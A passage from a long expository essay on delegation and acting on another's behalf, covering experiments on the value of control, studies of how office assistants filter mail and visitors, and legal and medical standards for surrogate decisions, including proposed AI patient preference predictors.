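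Fehr and colleagues think principals dislike being overruled. A principal who has delegated may discover where her favourite card is and then watch the agent choose a different one. She earns the same as if she hadn't known, but she can see what she gave up. To test this, they ran a version of the experiment in which principals could neither search nor make recommendations after delegating, so the agent could not overrule them. Principals delegated 67.1 percent of the time in this version, compared with 41.3 percent in a similar one that allowed overruling, even though delegation paid better when overruling was possible.

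The experiment also showed a drawback of leaving people with only the power to recommend. Agents in that position chose zero effort between 28.5 and 50.3 percent of the time, depending on the version, although the first five units of effort cost them only about 0.06 points. Others worked harder than they needed to, so average effort was close to what the theory predicts. Completed staff work demands the most effort from people in this position. If an employer often throws out finished drafts, some of his staff may stop finishing them.

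In these experiments, however, the agents were free to pursue their own interests. When they had control and knew the cards, they chose their own favourite 97.3 percent of the time. An assistant who owes her employer loyalty should choose his favourite, so he has less to fear from letting her decide, though he may not find it easier to do so.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) used a two-part experiment to measure what control is worth to people apart from the money it brings. In the first part, a principal chose the effort she would make if she ran a project herself, and the minimum effort she required from an agent before she would let him run it. Effort was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. At her minimum, she was indifferent between keeping control and giving it up, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs.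 In the second part, she put a price on each gamble without learning where it came from. If she cared only about the payoffs, the two prices should have been the same.

In one of the games, a principal who kept the decision and chose an effort of 50 would have an even chance of 195 or 75 points, an average of 135. If she delegated and the agent chose an effort of 40, she would have a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100, an average of 136. A principal who delegated only if the agent's effort was at least 60 would be requiring a gamble worth at least 154 points on average.

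On average, the 69 principals priced the gambles without control 16.7 percent higher than the gambles with it, so they had been giving up that much to keep control. The gap was positive for 83 percent of them and appeared in all ten games. It falls to 7.1 percent when measured by the gambles' average payoffs instead of the principals' prices. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the value they put on control, so they were not just paying a small fixed amount for the pleasure of deciding.

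Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's, although they had expected that conflict might make it more valuable. If employers behave this way, they may give up the most to keep the decisions they could most safely delegate. Their assistants may not press for those decisions either. In an experiment with 130 participants, Angst and Borowiecki (*Delegation and motivation*, 2013) found that agents did not favour delegation and considered having to decide rather burdensome.

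An employer who lets his assistant act with notice can still cancel what she has done, which may make it easier for him to delegate than it was for the principals in Fehr and colleagues' experiment, who could not take a decision back. But each notice also shows him a decision he might have made differently, and those principals delegated most readily when they could not find out whether they would have decided differently. If he keeps rewriting good replies, and mistakes in them would do little harm, he may do better to stop the notices and read a report on Fridays instead.

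## What studies of office assistants found

An employer who replaces his assistant's notices with a Friday report has to trust her to know which decisions would surprise him. Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008), in *Assistance*, studied assistants along with their principals and managers, and wrote that researchers had almost entirely ignored secretaries, perhaps the most typical assistants. Most of those who did study secretaries wanted to design better software for mail or interruptions, so they first found out how good assistants handled them.

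### Who gets past the assistant

In *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, Dabbish and Baker (2003) used hour-long interviews with six assistants to derive explicit rules for when to let someone interrupt. All six worked for deans or star professors at one university and had a reputation for being good at the job. Four were "gatekeepers", who sat next to or just outside the professor's office and controlled nearly all visits and calls.

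The model has 37 if-then rules. The assistant rates how important the interruption is and how important it must be to disturb the professor at that moment, both on the same four-point scale, and compares the two ratings.

| Level | Who is asking | What the assistant does first | A meeting at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A family member, or the university's president | Lets the person through at once, if at all possible | None |
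| High | A very close colleague, such as a co-author | Assumes the business is important, then checks what the professor is doing | Called at very short notice, or with very important people |
| Routine | Another colleague, or a student | Asks what it is about | Regularly scheduled |
| Low | Someone the professor doesn't know | Asks what it is about | Casual and unplanned |

When the assistant asks about a visitor's business, she combines how much it matters to the visitor with how important the visitor is. She then looks for signs of how busy the professor is. A do-not-disturb sign generally keeps out everyone below the top level. If the professor is in a meeting or on the phone, she goes by what she already knows about the conversation, including how confidential it is. If the professor is alone, she looks at the door, and a closed door means only something important should get through.

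A graduate student who turns up during the weekly lab meeting is a routine visitor. If he has a grant proposal due the next day, the assistant would probably knock. If he wants to talk about next term's timetable and the professor is alone behind a closed door, the assistant would probably ask him to come back.

The rules judge a visitor's business by its importance to the visitor, which an assistant can easily ask about but which can mislead her. A sale may matter a great deal to a salesman and hardly at all to the professor. A stranger from the maintenance department may care little about a broken freezer that holds three years of the professor's samples. A good assistant would presumably interrupt the professor about the freezer anyway, because she knows what is in it.

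Dabbish and Baker could trace 22 of the rules to particular statements in the interviews. Nine of the others deal with setting goals or acting on decisions already made, which leaves six with less direct support. They called the model a first draft and were only starting to compare it with what assistants decided and what their principals would have preferred. The model reflects how six respected assistants explained their work, which may differ from what they did when busy.

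### Two people in one mailbox

Mail gives an assistant more time to think than a visitor at the door does, and often more to decide. Gruen, Sidner and colleagues (1999), in *A Collaborative Assistant for Email*, watched managers and assistants go through mail together at a large American technology company. Senior executives commonly had their assistants print the messages and bring them to a daily meeting. The executive asked questions, dictated answers, corrected or approved letters the assistant had prepared, and gave her new tasks, which she often noted on the printed pages. Gruen and colleagues saw assistants give five kinds of help:

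- preparing a message before passing it on, for example by gathering information the manager would need
- choosing which messages needed the manager's attention, often putting them in order, and deciding whether any justified an immediate interruption
- adding facts, such as a reminder of where the sender worked
- carrying out several complicated steps in response to one short request
- pointing out things the manager might want to notice, such as a colleague's name in a message

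Of the five, choosing what the manager sees probably gives the assistant the most influence, because he can't correct her judgment of a message he never saw as easily as he can correct a letter she drafted badly.

In a separate set of sessions, a researcher stood in for a software email assistant and shared control of the mail program while the user talked. The more the researchers asked users to pretend they were talking to a computer, the more the users kept to simple commands. Users explained their larger aims much more readily when told to treat the researcher as a human helper who understood email and calendars. A helper who hears only "open the next message" is unlikely to notice that the user is trying to free up Thursday.

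For *Working Together Inside an Emailbox* (2005), Muller and Gruen interviewed sixteen assistants to senior managers at a large technology corporation. One described her job as making the boss look good. All sixteen had access to their manager's main mail account. Half said it received more than 100 messages on a typical day, and most checked it constantly.

The main difficulty for managers and assistants was knowing what the other had already done. Nine of the pairs copied each other on outgoing mail, and five assistants kept checking the sent folder for the manager's replies. Neither worked very well, because managers sometimes forgot to send the copy and checking another folder took time. Three assistants also wanted to know whether the manager had read a message, and had to call or write to ask.

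Four assistants typed notes into the incoming messages. In one example, the assistant summarized a long invitation as a request for a talk, noted that the manager would be in Denver that week, and added "I've told them no." The manager can see from her note what she did, and it is where he would look if he wondered about the invitation. Five assistants held daily "mail sessions" with their managers, by phone if necessary, so that they didn't have to interrupt with each question separately. Four sorted new mail by priority. One of them used separate folders for mail that needed attention that day, mail that needed some action or decision, mail for information only, and personal mail.

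Muller and Gruen also looked at shared mailboxes in other organisations, where the people sharing a mailbox sometimes had much less contact. One company published email addresses for several top executives, and a single clerical worker read everything that arrived. She had no formal training for the task and mostly forwarded messages to other departments. The executive whose name was on the website read none of them. Neither she nor her managers tracked what she forwarded, so nobody could tell whether a particular person had received an answer, and she had almost no way of learning whether she was using her considerable discretion well.

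### Drafting at 80 percent

The software company FlowFuse has written some of these habits into its handbook. Several people read the chief executive's mail, but only he sends replies. If his executive assistant feels over 80 percent certain what he would answer, she should "be optimistic, and draft a reply". She goes through the inbox before he starts work, halfway through her own day and before she finishes. She also prepares a short summary for their daily conversation, including every message with a meeting request.

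The threshold is fairly generous. At 80 percent, one draft in five would be wrong, and the chief executive would have to notice the error. With the invented figures used earlier ($20 for asking, $5 for reading a draft, four errors in five caught), a draft written at the threshold would cost $5 plus 4 percent of the loss from a wrong reply. That is cheaper than asking if the loss is below $375. The threshold suits a reply to a supplier about a delivery date much better than a reply to an investor about the company's accounts, but the rule is based only on certainty and leaves the assistant to judge the stakes.

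The chief executive keeps the power to send email, but his assistants still make some decisions. FlowFuse encourages them to act immediately when they are confident of the next step, including by creating calendar events. An invitation to someone outside the company may commit his time about as firmly as an email would. Assistants also delete unsolicited sales messages, irrelevant notifications and anything else of no lasting value. He reads every draft before it goes out, but he has no particular reason to look for a deleted message he doesn't know existed. He is therefore more likely to catch a badly worded draft than a promising customer's message that an assistant mistook for a sales pitch.

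### Strangers with limited access

An office assistant usually has years to learn who matters to her employer. In *EmailValet*, Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013) tested what strangers could do with access to part of someone's mailbox. They hired three assistants through an online marketplace at $8 an hour and had them find the tasks in people's email, such as returning a form or arranging a lunch.

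Beforehand, the researchers surveyed 585 Americans online about sharing their mail with such an assistant. Of these, 38 percent would share nothing, and another 35 percent would share only a few messages they picked by hand. The researchers therefore modelled their system on the valet key, which lets a parking attendant drive a car without opening everything in it, and named the system after it. By default, an assistant saw only the 100 most recent messages and could not search for others. Users could block messages from certain people or about subjects such as banking. Assistants could read mail and create tasks but not delete anything, and a log showed users everything their assistants did.

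Twenty-eight university students used the system for a week and received a $50 gift certificate. Each spent two working days under each of three arrangements, in random order. Only 16 took part consistently enough for Kokkalis and colleagues to measure how many of their tasks the students completed.

| Arrangement | Share of email tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The user saw the assistant's tasks and could add more | 58% |
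| The user could list tasks but did not see the assistant's | 29% |
| The user had no task list | 26% |

A list made no detectable difference unless somebody else helped to fill it. The test was small, with 16 students over six days, and results varied widely between users, but doubling the completion rate is a large effect. Some of the extra work may have been unimportant, since one participant accepted reminders for tasks that he or she wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write down.

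The assistants also got better at choosing tasks. Participants accepted 62 percent of the assistants' tasks on the first day and 85 percent on the last. Kokkalis and colleagues attributed this mainly to feedback and growing familiarity, and one assistant said she understood her clients' conversations better as time went on. The acceptance rate alone can't rule out that participants also became easier to please. The assistants still missed about three in ten of the tasks participants wanted, sometimes because the participant got to a new message first.

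At the start, 18 of the 28 participants felt somewhat uncomfortable about letting a stranger read their mail. By the end, 11 of the 28 felt more comfortable and nobody felt less so. One participant had blocked messages from her boyfriend, and unblocked them when she realised he was sending her things to do. Participants rarely looked at the log, which the researchers compared to a security blanket. People who volunteer for such a study are presumably less worried about privacy than most, so these figures don't show that the reluctant people in the survey would have become comfortable within a week.

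### Learning what the principal wants

Assistants in these studies learned a good deal without being deliberately taught. Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent Assistants*, reviewed seven studies of human assistants and cited Erickson and colleagues' finding that good assistants closely observe their principals' preferences. Assistants skim the principal's mail and keep track of what is going on as part of the job, and in doing so they see whom he answers within minutes and whom he leaves until Friday. In the mail sessions that Gruen and colleagues watched, the assistant heard the principal dictate some answers and change others.

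Some knowledge carries over from one principal to the next. The assistants in the university study broadly agreed that family members and the president should get through. But Dabbish and Baker noted that an assistant must to some extent learn how important each person is to her own professor. An assistant who moves from a dean's office to a biologist's can still let spouses through, but will need to find out who the biologist's co-authors are.

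Assistants learn faster from a correction when it comes with a reason. The remote assistants saw which tasks users had accepted, declined or added themselves, and users could attach a comment. When one user declined a task without explanation, the assistant asked whether to make tasks from that sender at all, and the user said yes. If the assistant hadn't asked, she might have wrongly ignored the sender from then on. These assistants most often lacked background that no single correction could supply, and they asked for a short fact sheet about each user, including profession and place of residence.

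### How an assistant's freedom grows

These studies contain less evidence about how assistants gain freedom than about how they learn. The EmailValet trial ran for a week, and Muller and Gruen interviewed each assistant once, so neither study could follow an assistant from a cautious start to declining a speaking invitation on her own. In the EmailValet trial, some users let their assistants see more, but the assistants never gained the right to do more. The people interviewed before the trial wanted closer monitoring if an assistant could write replies or archive mail, so they might have been slower to trust an assistant to act than to read.

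At FlowFuse, an assistant can draft a reply when she is 80 percent sure of the chief executive's answer, so she can draft more as she gets to know him, without any change to the rule. She might be that sure about a handful of messages in her first week, and about most of them after a year of reading his replies. Her authority to send messages doesn't grow unless the company decides to expand it. An employer who keeps approving what his assistant does may also widen her legal authority, whether or not he means to.

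Formal job descriptions are little help in judging how far this has gone. In a 2025 World Administrators Alliance survey of 3,221 administrative professionals in 69 countries, 43 percent said their job title did not reflect the work they did, according to PA Life, a magazine for assistants.

An assistant can also lose influence without anyone intending it. For *Managerial Use and Emerging Norms*, Grudin spent six months observing at Boeing in 1997 and 1998 and interviewed 20 employees there. One executive secretary wanted to stamp out a new calendar feature that let people accept meetings with a click. Previously, when her boss asked her to schedule a meeting someone had proposed, she could warn him if it was risky to accept. With the new feature, he sometimes accepted before she had seen the invitation, so she could no longer warn him first and might have to cancel, which was more awkward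 than declining. A more junior administrator who worked with her loved the feature because it saved typing.

Assistants outside offices seem to use their initiative about as freely as those in offices. The studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed also covered people who help surgeons, doctors and teachers. Assistants started the work themselves in 53 percent of cases, acted on direct instructions in 35 percent and combined the two in the rest. These are probably percentages of the 40 activities that the reviewers identified, which they fit almost exactly. The review calls them percentages of articles, but seven articles can't produce these figures. They show how often researchers described initiative, which may differ from how often assistants took it. In a minority of cases, the assistant briefly took over the principal's role, for instance when a teacher had to leave the classroom or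 a surgeon was running late.

### Assistants who use AI

These office studies mostly cover a few people at a single university or large company, and researchers often looked for assistants with a good reputation, so the studies reveal little about assistants whose employers are right to keep checking on them. The newest dates from 2013, and the work has changed since then. According to the American Society of Administrative Professionals (ASAP, 2024), 26 percent of administrative professionals used AI at work in 2024. In an early 2025 survey by Shelagh Donnelly, who writes and speaks about the profession, 29 percent of assistants used generative AI daily or almost daily and another 49 percent used it occasionally. By 2026, more than three-quarters used AI every day, according to ASAP's *The AI Conversation Is Missing Something About Administrative Professionals*.

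The three surveys used different questions and different groups of people, so the size of the rise is uncertain, though there almost certainly was one. It is also hard to tell from them which decisions assistants now leave to the software. In the Associated Press article *The CEO who vowed to 'fire anyone who doesn't use AI'* (Savage, 2026), for example, Oana Manolache, who runs a webinar software company, says that the executive assistant Stephanie Martinez uses AI for notes and meeting preparation so that she can concentrate on judgment calls and executives' relationships.

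The division is less clear in another of Manolache's examples. When the company wanted more customer reviews, Martinez had AI go through all its correspondence with customers, pick out good people to ask and draft the emails. Choosing whom to ask takes judgment, much like the filtering that assistants did by hand in 1999. Martinez could check the list quickly if she knew most of the customers, but otherwise she would have had trouble spotting a good candidate the AI had left out.

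AI may also affect how assistants learn. An assistant who reads summaries instead of the messages could miss the hesitation in a manager's reply that would have taught her something about the sender. But Deanna Danger, who assists the chief information officer at Vanderbilt University, says she used to type out what people said in meetings and can now take part in the discussion because software takes the notes.

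## Judging what the principal would want

An assistant who misjudges her employer's wishes usually finds out when he corrects her draft, but a daughter who holds power of attorney for her widowed mother gets no corrections once the mother has dementia. Suppose the mother was paying her grandson's college fees of $12,000 a year, and he has two years left. Her nursing home costs $56,000 a year more than her income, and she has $200,000 in savings. The money for the remaining fees would cover that shortfall for about five months. The daughter has to decide whether to keep paying the fees.

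The daughter could go by any of three standards. Her mother's *known expectations* are what she has said or shown she wants. *Substituted judgment* means deciding as her mother would have, even on questions her mother never considered. *Best interests* means deciding by what is good for her mother, whatever her mother would have chosen. If the mother once said, "I'll see him through college even if I end up in a home," the daughter knows what she expects. If the mother only paid the bill each September and they never discussed a situation like this one, the daughter has to work out what her mother would have done. If the daughter considers only her mother's comfort, she will probably stop paying.

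*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on medical decisions for children, divides substituted judgment into the question of what the person would have decided in these circumstances and the moral claim that whoever decides for her ought to do the same. The daughter could be certain that her mother would have spent her last dollar on the boy and still wonder whether she should do so on her mother's behalf.

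### Known expectations first

Section 114(a) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The principal can't change this rule in the power of attorney. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws put expectations first because it thought substituted judgment, or deciding as the principal would, better protects the self-determination of someone who has lost capacity. The principal need not have written her expectations down, but the commentary recommends doing so when they might look contrary to her interests, in case a relative later challenges the agent in court.

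The daughter may well have authority to pay the fees without the express grant she would need for a birthday present. Under section 213, general authority over family maintenance covers appropriate education, including college, for anyone the principal customarily supported, and the limits on gifts don't apply. Whether she should pay them depends on section 114.

The Act does not define a reasonable expectation. Whitton's *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (2013) asks whether an agent needs specific instructions or can rely on the principal's general values. Whitton was the Act's Reporter, but the article gives her own views. She and Lawrence Frolik had reviewed the case law and surveyed guardians for a national conference, and found that substituted judgment and best interests did not divide neatly into two models. They instead arranged the two standards on a scale, where the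 decision-maker moves down a step only if the step above gives no answer.

| Step | What the decider goes by | What it might mean for the fees |
|---|---|---|
| Strict substituted judgment | Specific directions or wishes | She said she would pay until he graduated, even if she needed care |
| Expanded substituted judgment | Her general statements, actions, values and preferences | She paid for two years and gave up holidays to do it |
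| Expanded best interest | Benefits and burdens to her, and effects on others that a reasonable person in her position would consider | Nobody knows her views, but most grandmothers with her savings would mind if he had to drop out |
| Strict best interest | What is good for her, with no evidence of what she would want | The money stays in the bank for her care |

The third step is an old idea. In *In re Whitbread* (1816), an English court increased the allowance paid to a niece of a man who had lost capacity. He had left no instructions about her, but the court reasoned that someone in his circumstances would rather pay than be embarrassed by her poverty.

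The widow's daughter is probably on the second step. Her mother's two years of payments show that she wanted the boy to have a degree, but she made them while living at home with no nursing bills. With $2 million in savings, the daughter could rely on that history without much worry. With $200,000, she still has a decent case, since the money left after the fees would cover just over three years of care. With only $30,000, she would have to assume that her mother would be willing to go short herself to help him, and the past payments are weak evidence of that.

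Whitton's example shows how unevenly this kind of knowledge can spread through a family. Douglas names his wife as his agent and his eldest son as her successor. He and his wife have paid towards the eldest son's house, their daughter's law degree and their younger son's legal bills for drink-driving, and they adjust their children's inheritances to even things out. His wife knows all this, but the children don't know how much the others received, and the two brothers don't get on. If the eldest son takes over, he may sincerely believe he is following his father's expectations even though he knows only about a third of them.

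Section 114 requires Douglas's son to follow only what he "actually" knows of his father's wishes. Whitton and Frolik's proposed wording for guardians also covers what they could find out, so a guardian in the son's place would have to ask his siblings or read the bank statements. Whitton suggests lawyers could copy this wording into powers of attorney. Douglas might do better still to tell his son about the payments, since old statements would show the amounts but not the reasons.

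### Past wishes as evidence in England

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for a person without capacity to decide in that person's best interests. Section 4 lists what the decider must consider, as far as it can reasonably be found out. The list includes the person's past and present wishes and feelings (especially anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity), the beliefs and values likely to influence her, and other factors she would probably have considered herself. The decider must also help her take part as far as possible, and consult her family and carers where practicable.

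English law considers much the same material as Whitton's upper steps, but as evidence of best interests rather than a replacement for them. In *Aintree v James* (2013), Lady Hale explained that the purpose of the best interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view, but that his wishes need not prevail. In 2017 the Law Commission proposed requiring decision-makers to give particular weight to the person's wishes, but the 2019 amending Act left this out.

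The attorney would probably need the Court of Protection's approval to pay the grandson's fees, because the Act lets attorneys make only reasonable gifts to charities and on customary occasions such as birthdays. In *Re P* (2009), a case about making a will for someone without capacity, Mr Justice Lewison accepted that being remembered with affection for having done the right thing is in many people's best interests. A judge who took that view could easily let a grandmother with $200,000 finish paying the fees.

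The two laws can lead to different decisions when following a clear wish would leave the person worse off. Suppose the mother had said that the fees should come first even if she had to move to a cheaper home, and the cheaper home is grim. Her American agent starts from that wish and can refuse to follow it only by arguing that it was not a reasonable expectation. An English judge can accept that she meant it and still decide that the move would harm her too much. The judge also considers her present feelings, so if she is happy where she is and any talk of moving distresses her, that is a reason against the move.

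The American order respects the mother more, provided that the daughter reports her wishes honestly. "She would have wanted it" is hard to disprove when the mother can no longer speak for herself, whereas a judge can more easily check whether the cheaper home has enough nurses. But the best-interests standard leaves more room for the decider's own idea of a good life, and a daughter who thinks college is a waste of money could use her mother's care needs to justify stopping payment.

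### Trustees and letters of wishes

A trustee must make a similar judgment about a settlor who may have died decades ago. Many settlors therefore leave a *letter of wishes* alongside a trust that gives the trustees wide discretion. In it, a settlor might ask them to put the grandchildren's education first and to avoid giving anyone a large sum before the age of 25. Settlors can rewrite the letter without changing the trust, and they can be candid in it, for example about a son's gambling. In *Breakspear v Ackland* (2008), the English High Court held that trustees may normally keep such a letter from the beneficiaries.

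The trustees should take the letter seriously, but it does not bind them. If they simply did what it said, they would not be exercising their discretion. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the court set aside the decisions of trustees who had for years signed whatever documents the settlor put in front of them, without realising that they had a choice. An agent, by contrast, can often do her job well by doing as her principal asks without thinking about it.

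Courts examine how trustees reached a decision much more than whether it was a good one. The leading English authority is *Pitt v Holt* (2013). Mrs Pitt managed the affairs of her husband, who had suffered serious head injuries in a road accident. On professional advice, she put his compensation into a trust. Nobody noticed that this would cause a large inheritance tax bill, which a slightly different trust would have avoided. The Supreme Court held that a judge may set aside a decision within a fiduciary's powers if the fiduciary failed to consider something relevant and the failure was serious enough to be a breach of duty, but not merely because the judge would have decided differently. Mrs Pitt had not breached her duty, because she had sought and followed apparently competent advice. She won on the separate ground that she had made a grave mistake.

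Suppose trustees read a letter asking them to put education first, then refuse to pay a grandson's fees because his disabled cousin needs a carer. A court would be very unlikely to interfere. If they refused without opening the letter, the grandson would have a much better case, even if refusing was sensible.

### How well people predict

Medical researchers have done much of the work on whether people can predict what someone else would want, although Section 114 does not cover medical decisions. They can't ask an unconscious patient, so they describe an imaginary illness to someone who still has capacity and ask which treatments he would accept. Then they ask his *surrogate*, the person who would decide for him, to predict his answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma on a ventilator for months after a stroke, and the researchers ask whether doctors should try to revive him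 if his heart stops.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report their 2006 review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

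*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, had similar findings, with a median agreement of 71 percent. Half of its results fell between 64 and 75 percent, and the full range was 33 to 100 percent.

These percentages can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because most patients answer some questions the same way. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study of hypothetical strokes, found that surrogates agreed with patients 76.5 percent of the time overall. In one scenario, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and 192 surrogates predicted their patient's answer correctly. But a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 195 times. Researchers correct for this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In this study, kappa ranged from slightly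 below zero to 0.18.

Evidence is mixed on whether surrogates judge more accurately when they have discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in their review. The 2024 review includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to patients talk about their values. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* reports a randomised trial at a Portuguese hospital, where a doctor went through the patient's written wishes with one group of patients and carers. A month later, agreement had improved on eight of twelve questions in that group and on three of twelve in the other. The trial included only 58 pairs and the difference was not statistically significant, so it can't settle whether such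 discussions help.

Conversation does seem to make surrogates more confident. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, reports that earlier research suggests conversation mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people said that past conversations gave them confidence that they were making the right choice. That confidence may comfort a widower, but a daughter who has had one serious talk with her mother should be careful about how much she relies on it.

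One difficulty is that people project their own wishes onto the principal. The partners in the mixed-methods study believed that they should follow each other's wishes, but could not entirely put their own aside. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a survey in which Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people about a hypothetical unconscious 85-year-old patient. Those who would want life support for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. When the patient had dementia, people were less likely to recommend it, even if the patient had asked for it in writing. Relatives know more about the patient than these respondents did, but they also have more at stake. The widow's daughter may dread nursing homes or stand to inherit the savings, and either could affect what she thinks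 her mother would say.

Surrogates also don't always base their decisions mainly on what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review which found that relatives predicted preferences better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Even so, it is unfair to expect perfect predictions, because patients' own preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

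### Predicting by computer

Shalowitz and colleagues also compared relatives' predictions with those of a crude rule for all patients, based on surveys of Americans. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if, and only if, there is at least a 1 percent chance that he will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate. Where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5 percent of the time and relatives were right 78.4 percent of the time. Those scenarios were probably easier than average, and the researchers often had to turn vague phrases such as "unlikely" into a prediction. Even so, relatives with years of knowledge of the patient did no better than a rule that uses only his prognosis.

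In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to ask large numbers of people about imaginary illnesses, and about their own age, religion, education and general attitudes. A computer would then find the treatment that people most like the patient tend to want.

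In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The first model used demographic facts, the second used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used richer personal data. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, but the best was right only 70.6 percent of the time, and that result covers only one question.

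*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on one person's own data, such as emails, blog posts and medical records, so that doctors could use it to predict what the patient would have said. As of April 2026, the team had not finished or formally tested a prototype. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

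The 85 percent accuracy figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. It can't be compared directly with surrogates' accuracy, although Earp and colleagues suggest it would be much better than most surrogates achieve. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers after two weeks, the raw accuracy is 68 percent. The survey also asked about social attitudes and offered different answer choices from a yes-or-no question about a ventilator. The result is good evidence that an interview gives a model a lot of information about someone, but weak evidence that the model would predict a patient's wishes better than a spouse would.

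*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the medical case. Fifteen people in four workshops trained a prototype to speak for them about their future care, and agreed with it 86.7 percent of the time. The group was small, and it is easier to agree with a proxy you have just trained than for the proxy to predict your answers blind. Still, the result suggests that people could remove much of the guesswork by correcting the proxy while they are well, as an employer corrects a draft.

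### Statistics and the patient's own reasons

Critics of the original predictor object more to its reliance on what similar people would want than to its errors. Suppose that 90 percent of people like the widow would refuse a ventilator. A doctor who withholds one for that reason will usually be right, but has treated her as a member of a group rather than as someone with reasons of her own. Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version largely to answer this objection.

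Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (a P4 is the personalised predictor), argues that it doesn't. If the patient's data contain something relevant to the decision, such as a letter telling her sister that she never wanted to live on a machine, her family can read it and see its date and tone. A model trained on the letter loses both, and could give the same weight to a joke. If the data contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population and expresses them in her style, so a guess about people like her sounds like something she said. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search her papers and show the family her exact words, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

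This argument is strong when there is either a plain statement or no evidence at all. Much of the evidence falls in between, on Whitton's second step. The widow may never have mentioned ventilators, but stopped two courses of treatment because they made her too tired to garden, and complained for years about how her husband died. A search could find all three facts, but somebody would still have to infer what they mean for a ventilator, and surrogates have an unimpressive record at that kind of inference. Researchers can test whether a model would do better, as Earp and colleagues say. Until they have, it seems wiser to give the family the letters before any prediction.

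Earp and colleagues answer the objection that a model can't understand a patient's reasons by saying it can still offer reasons for people to check. It might cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he never wanted to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. That helps only if the email exists and the model used it, and this condition makes their proposal quite similar to Marchegiani's search.

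Unreliable records are another problem. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. Medical records also often leave out the wishes of marginalised patients. A model trained on such records can't easily tell whether a missing order reflects the patient's preference or a doctor's failure to discuss it. According to the article, models based on one patient's own data should do much better, though they would have little to learn from if the patient rarely writes anything down.

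There is also some doubt about what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient whose terror of needles would have made him refuse a drip. They agree with a critic, Schwan, that the aim is treatment consistent with his deeper values, so he should get the drip. This is humane, but it shifts the aim from what he would have decided towards what is good for him. It also makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers score accuracy against what people say they would choose, including choices driven by such fears.

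### Who decides, as well as what

Even if a computer became clearly more accurate than relatives, that would not necessarily mean it should decide. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decision is made or about who makes it, and the answer seems to vary a good deal. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how far a surrogate could override their instructions if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-nine percent would allow no leeway, and 31 percent would allow complete leeway. A surrogate who overrides the instructions of a patient in the latter group has not necessarily failed that patient.

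People can have good reasons for this. A husband may trust his wife to notice something at the bedside that he could not have foreseen, or may think that after forty years of marriage the decision belongs to her. He may also care more about what she can live with afterwards than about whether doctors try a second round of antibiotics. A score that counts matching answers doesn't measure any of these reasons.

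Surrogates' own views are not always a safe guide to the patient's. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Some also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The article also notes that patients in earlier research strongly supported predictors, so a surrogate who wants to be in charge can't assume that the patient wants that too.

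The widow can settle this while she is well. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a chosen surrogate or a predictor to decide, and she could say something similar about money. If she tells her daughter, "Pay the fees if you can, but use your own judgment," she expects her daughter to use her own judgment, and section 114 requires the daughter to do so. The daughter would still have to consider her mother's care directly and not just her own inheritance, but she could stop the payments without proving that her mother would have stopped them too.

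## Records, reports and approval after the fact

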